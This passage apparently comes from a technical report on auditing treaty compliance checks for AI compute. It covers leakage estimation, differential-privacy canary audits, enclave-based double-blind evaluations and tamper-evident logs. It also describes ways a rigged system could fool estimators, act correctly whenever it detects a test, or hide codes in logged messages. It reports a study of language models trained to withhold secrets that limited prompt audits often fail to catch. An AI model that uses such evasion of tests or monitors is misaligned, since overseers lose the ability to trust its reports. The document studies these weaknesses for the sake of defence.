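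With 100 secrets and 100,000 outputs, counting frequencies had not come within 10% of the right answer after 500,000 examples, while one nearest-neighbour method did so after 2,967. But no method is best for every system. Cherubin and colleagues rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no estimator can guarantee its accuracy on a limited sample for every possible system. They recommend trying several and choosing the one that converges fastest. This is sensible for an honest system, but someone who rigged a device could design it to fool all the estimators.

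The accuracy figures also need careful reading because they refer to the chance that the best guess is *wrong*. In the system with the random table, a blind guess is wrong 99% of the time, and the best guess after an observation is wrong 97.9% of the time. The chance of being right has roughly doubled, so the leakage is about 1 bit. An estimate of 99% would mean no leakage at all, but it is within 1.2% of the correct figure. Every method came within 5% of the correct figure after only five examples, but that is too imprecise to show almost anything about the leakage.

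The start day has the same problem. A year of verdicts lowers the chance of a wrong guess from 99.7% to 97.3%, so an estimate with a 5% error could miss the entire 3.3-bit leak. Estimation can't work for a signing key, because no feasible number of trials could distinguish a 1 in 2^256 chance of guessing the key from a 1 in 2^128 chance.

Newer methods train neural networks to estimate mutual information, but they don't remove the difficulty. *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) reports that later work disproved a claimed formula for the number of samples needed. The true number may be larger, especially if a few outliers strongly affect the mutual information. A rare fail verdict that identifies the start day is such an outlier.

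### Leaks that tests miss

Even a large sample can miss a rare output. If a device prints the whole signing key with probability one in a million on each run, testers would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it printed the key only after a particular 64-bit challenge, testers who chose challenges at random would almost certainly never see it.

Feng and Stiller measured how often a limited audit misses leaks. They trained language models to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. For each of 48 combinations of model and secret, they ran every prompt in a fixed set of 4,096, and found that 30 combinations leaked. An auditor who tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts would miss an average of 41% of those 30 leaks. If only one prompt revealed the secret, the auditor would need to try 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding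 it. If 256 random prompts revealed nothing, the auditor could be 95% confident only that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts would reveal the secret.

Batch size also affected the results. When the same prompts were run in batches of eight instead of one at a time, 342 of them changed between leaking and not leaking, and one combination changed from safe to unsafe. Repeating the one-at-a-time runs in the same order gave identical outputs. An audit of a compliance check should therefore use the same hardware, software and batch sizes as the real checks.

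Sampling can still support an upper bound if the check is honest and its errors are independent. Suppose the prover wants to hide whether a cluster hosts a military model, and the parties run about 3,700 test workloads with such a model and 3,700 without. If none causes a false alarm, they can be 95% confident that both false alarm rates are below 0.1%. Each verdict then leaks at most log2 1.001 ≈ 0.0014 bits, and a year of verdicts leaks at most 0.53 bits. To meet the 0.26-bit budget for this secret, they would need about 7,500 runs of each kind without a false alarm. The bound also depends on the test workloads being representative, and the real military model may be unusual in a way that no substitute copies.

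### Testing a claimed epsilon with planted records

Most audits of differential privacy look for traces of planted records, which researchers call *canaries*. The older method trains a model hundreds of times, with and without a particular record, and measures how well an attacker can tell the difference. If the attack detects the record with probability TPR when it is present and wrongly reports it with probability FPR when it is absent, then

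ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR)

after allowing for sampling error and assuming no δ. Applied to the timing measurements by Kirschte and colleagues, the formula suggests an ε of about 5 where the claimed value was 0.1. The estimate is rough, because it depends on a single wrongly flagged model out of 500. But even with a generous allowance for chance, ε would be about 3, provided that they had fixed the cut-off in advance.

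Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit with one training run. The auditor prepares m canaries and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the result of each toss, and may skip the uncertain ones. Under ε-differential privacy, the number of correct guesses out of r tends to be no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε), as in randomised response. At confidence level 1 − β, the auditor can reject the claimed ε if the number of correct guesses exceeds

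r e^ε/(1+e^ε) + √(½ r ln(1/β))

One test of this method used an image classifier with a proven upper limit of ε = 4. With access to the model's weights throughout training, the audit showed that ε was at least 1.8. The true value could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4, so the audit found no violation of the limit but didn't show that the model was more private than the proof guaranteed. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

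Later work has tried to close this gap. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin toss as a bit that the auditor tries to receive through the trained model. It notes that the single-run method does not give the best possible bound in general, and that it falls short for Gaussian noise, one of the most common kinds, however carefully the auditor tunes the method. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) is about improving the auditor's guesses when the auditor cannot interfere with training. It also describes a 2024 method that gave better estimates by inserting one canary from each of many small sets and having the auditor identify it.

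*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) instead adjusts the pixels of the planted images to make them better test cases. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proves that, for the standard private training method, the canary scores approach a bell curve as more steps contribute to them, and uses this to get a bound from one run. The bell curve is an extra assumption that is reasonable for software that follows the standard method, but less so for a device that someone may have rigged.

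The single-run test is easy to adapt to noisy verdicts. Suppose the prover says its relay adds noise at ε = 1, which means it flips 26.9% of verdicts. If the parties feed it 1,000 random test verdicts, about 731 should come through unchanged. If 770 or more do, the parties can be 95% confident that ε is above 1 and the relay adds too little noise. If exactly 731 do, the formula gives a lower bound on ε of only 0.81. With 100,000 test verdicts and the same proportion unchanged, the bound would be 0.98.

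A relay could pass this test and still leak every verdict. If its coin follows a secret pattern that the verifier knows, the relay will flip the right share of verdicts, and the verifier can undo each flip. The prover therefore has to examine where the random numbers come from as well as how often they change a verdict.

### Who can run the tests

Neither party's measurements are enough alone. The verifier can't take the prover's word that a check is accurate, and the prover can't give the verifier its secrets to test with. A verifier that discovered a leak would have a reason to keep quiet and use it, while a prover might exaggerate a leak to avoid inspections. Cankaya adds that either side can practise attacks in secret on a replica of the equipment, so a clean record in public tests does not show that nobody has found a weakness.

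Both sides can watch the same experiment if the test data isn't secret. They can load a random test key or a harmless model and check whether the verdicts depend on it. A rigged device might work correctly whenever it detects a test, so the prover should also insert test keys during normal operation without warning.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used stand-in data for part of a real evaluation process. An outside evaluator wanted to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without showing Google its prompts, and Google did not want to hand over the model. First, each side can develop its code against a mock version of the other's model or data. Both then check a signed hash of the software in a secure enclave, send in the real model and data, and approve the code before it runs.

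The trial worked, but the evaluator still had to trust Google in several ways. Google could not rewrite the model to use only open-source parts, so the evaluator couldn't inspect all the code. Google's cloud hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and checked the evidence of what was running there. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys. Two organisations that want to cooperate may accept this, but rival states probably wouldn't.

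An enclave can also run the audit itself. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on the Llama 3.1 model while protecting sensitive data when the model provider and auditor distrust each other. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) covers the case where the prover's source code is secret. One enclave builds the program and certifies which source code it came from. Another audits that source code and certifies the result. The verifier can then match both certificates with the hash of the running program to confirm that the audit covered it.

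The value of such a certificate depends on the audit behind it. Imamura notes that a proof checker can establish a theorem under stated assumptions, while a certificate from random testing means only that those tests found no failure. The prover could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the treaty should name the audits in advance and require the prover to report every result. Those results also count against the leakage budget. If twenty tests on secret code each return pass or fail, they can leak up to 20 bits about the code.

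These designs rely on the companies that make the enclaves. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial hardware to withstand foreign governments or the vendors' own governments. For a treaty, the parties could instead run the audit on the separately trusted computers in the auditing environment.

### Logs that both sides keep

A ledger is useful only if nobody can change it unnoticed. Rowstron's prototype links its records in a hash chain. Each new hash covers the latest query to the private files, the answer and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. The prover and the auditor both sign the chain as it grows. A separate report, encrypted with the prover's key, contains the auditor's full reasoning. The prover can reveal this report later if there is a dispute, but doing so could disclose far more than the original answers, so it would need its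 own allowance.

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system in which data about a user can leave an enclave only after a separate log confirms that it has recorded the data's exact contents, the recipient and the reason for sending it. In a test where an AI agent made frequent calls to outside services, the log added 0.44% to the time each task took.

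They also had to stop an operator from keeping one log and showing the user another, or from restoring an old copy that lacked recent entries. Their log has a fixed cryptographic identity, and the user checks that the enclave writes to the same log the user reads. Two states could more simply each keep a copy of the log and compare the latest hashes every month. A deleted or altered entry would make the hashes differ. Cankaya suggests that the equipment also sign running summaries of its output, so that the verifier can detect when the prover drops a verdict.

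A log of this kind shows that a message was sent, but not whether it contained a hidden code. Shiina and colleagues assume that an operator will avoid hidden codes because the log preserves them for later scrutiny. That assumption is weaker for an intelligence service, which might be content to have its code discovered ten years later. Their system also does not address timing channels. Under a treaty, each party would have to record every verdict's arrival time on its own clock, and inspectors would still have to look for signals that bypassed the log.
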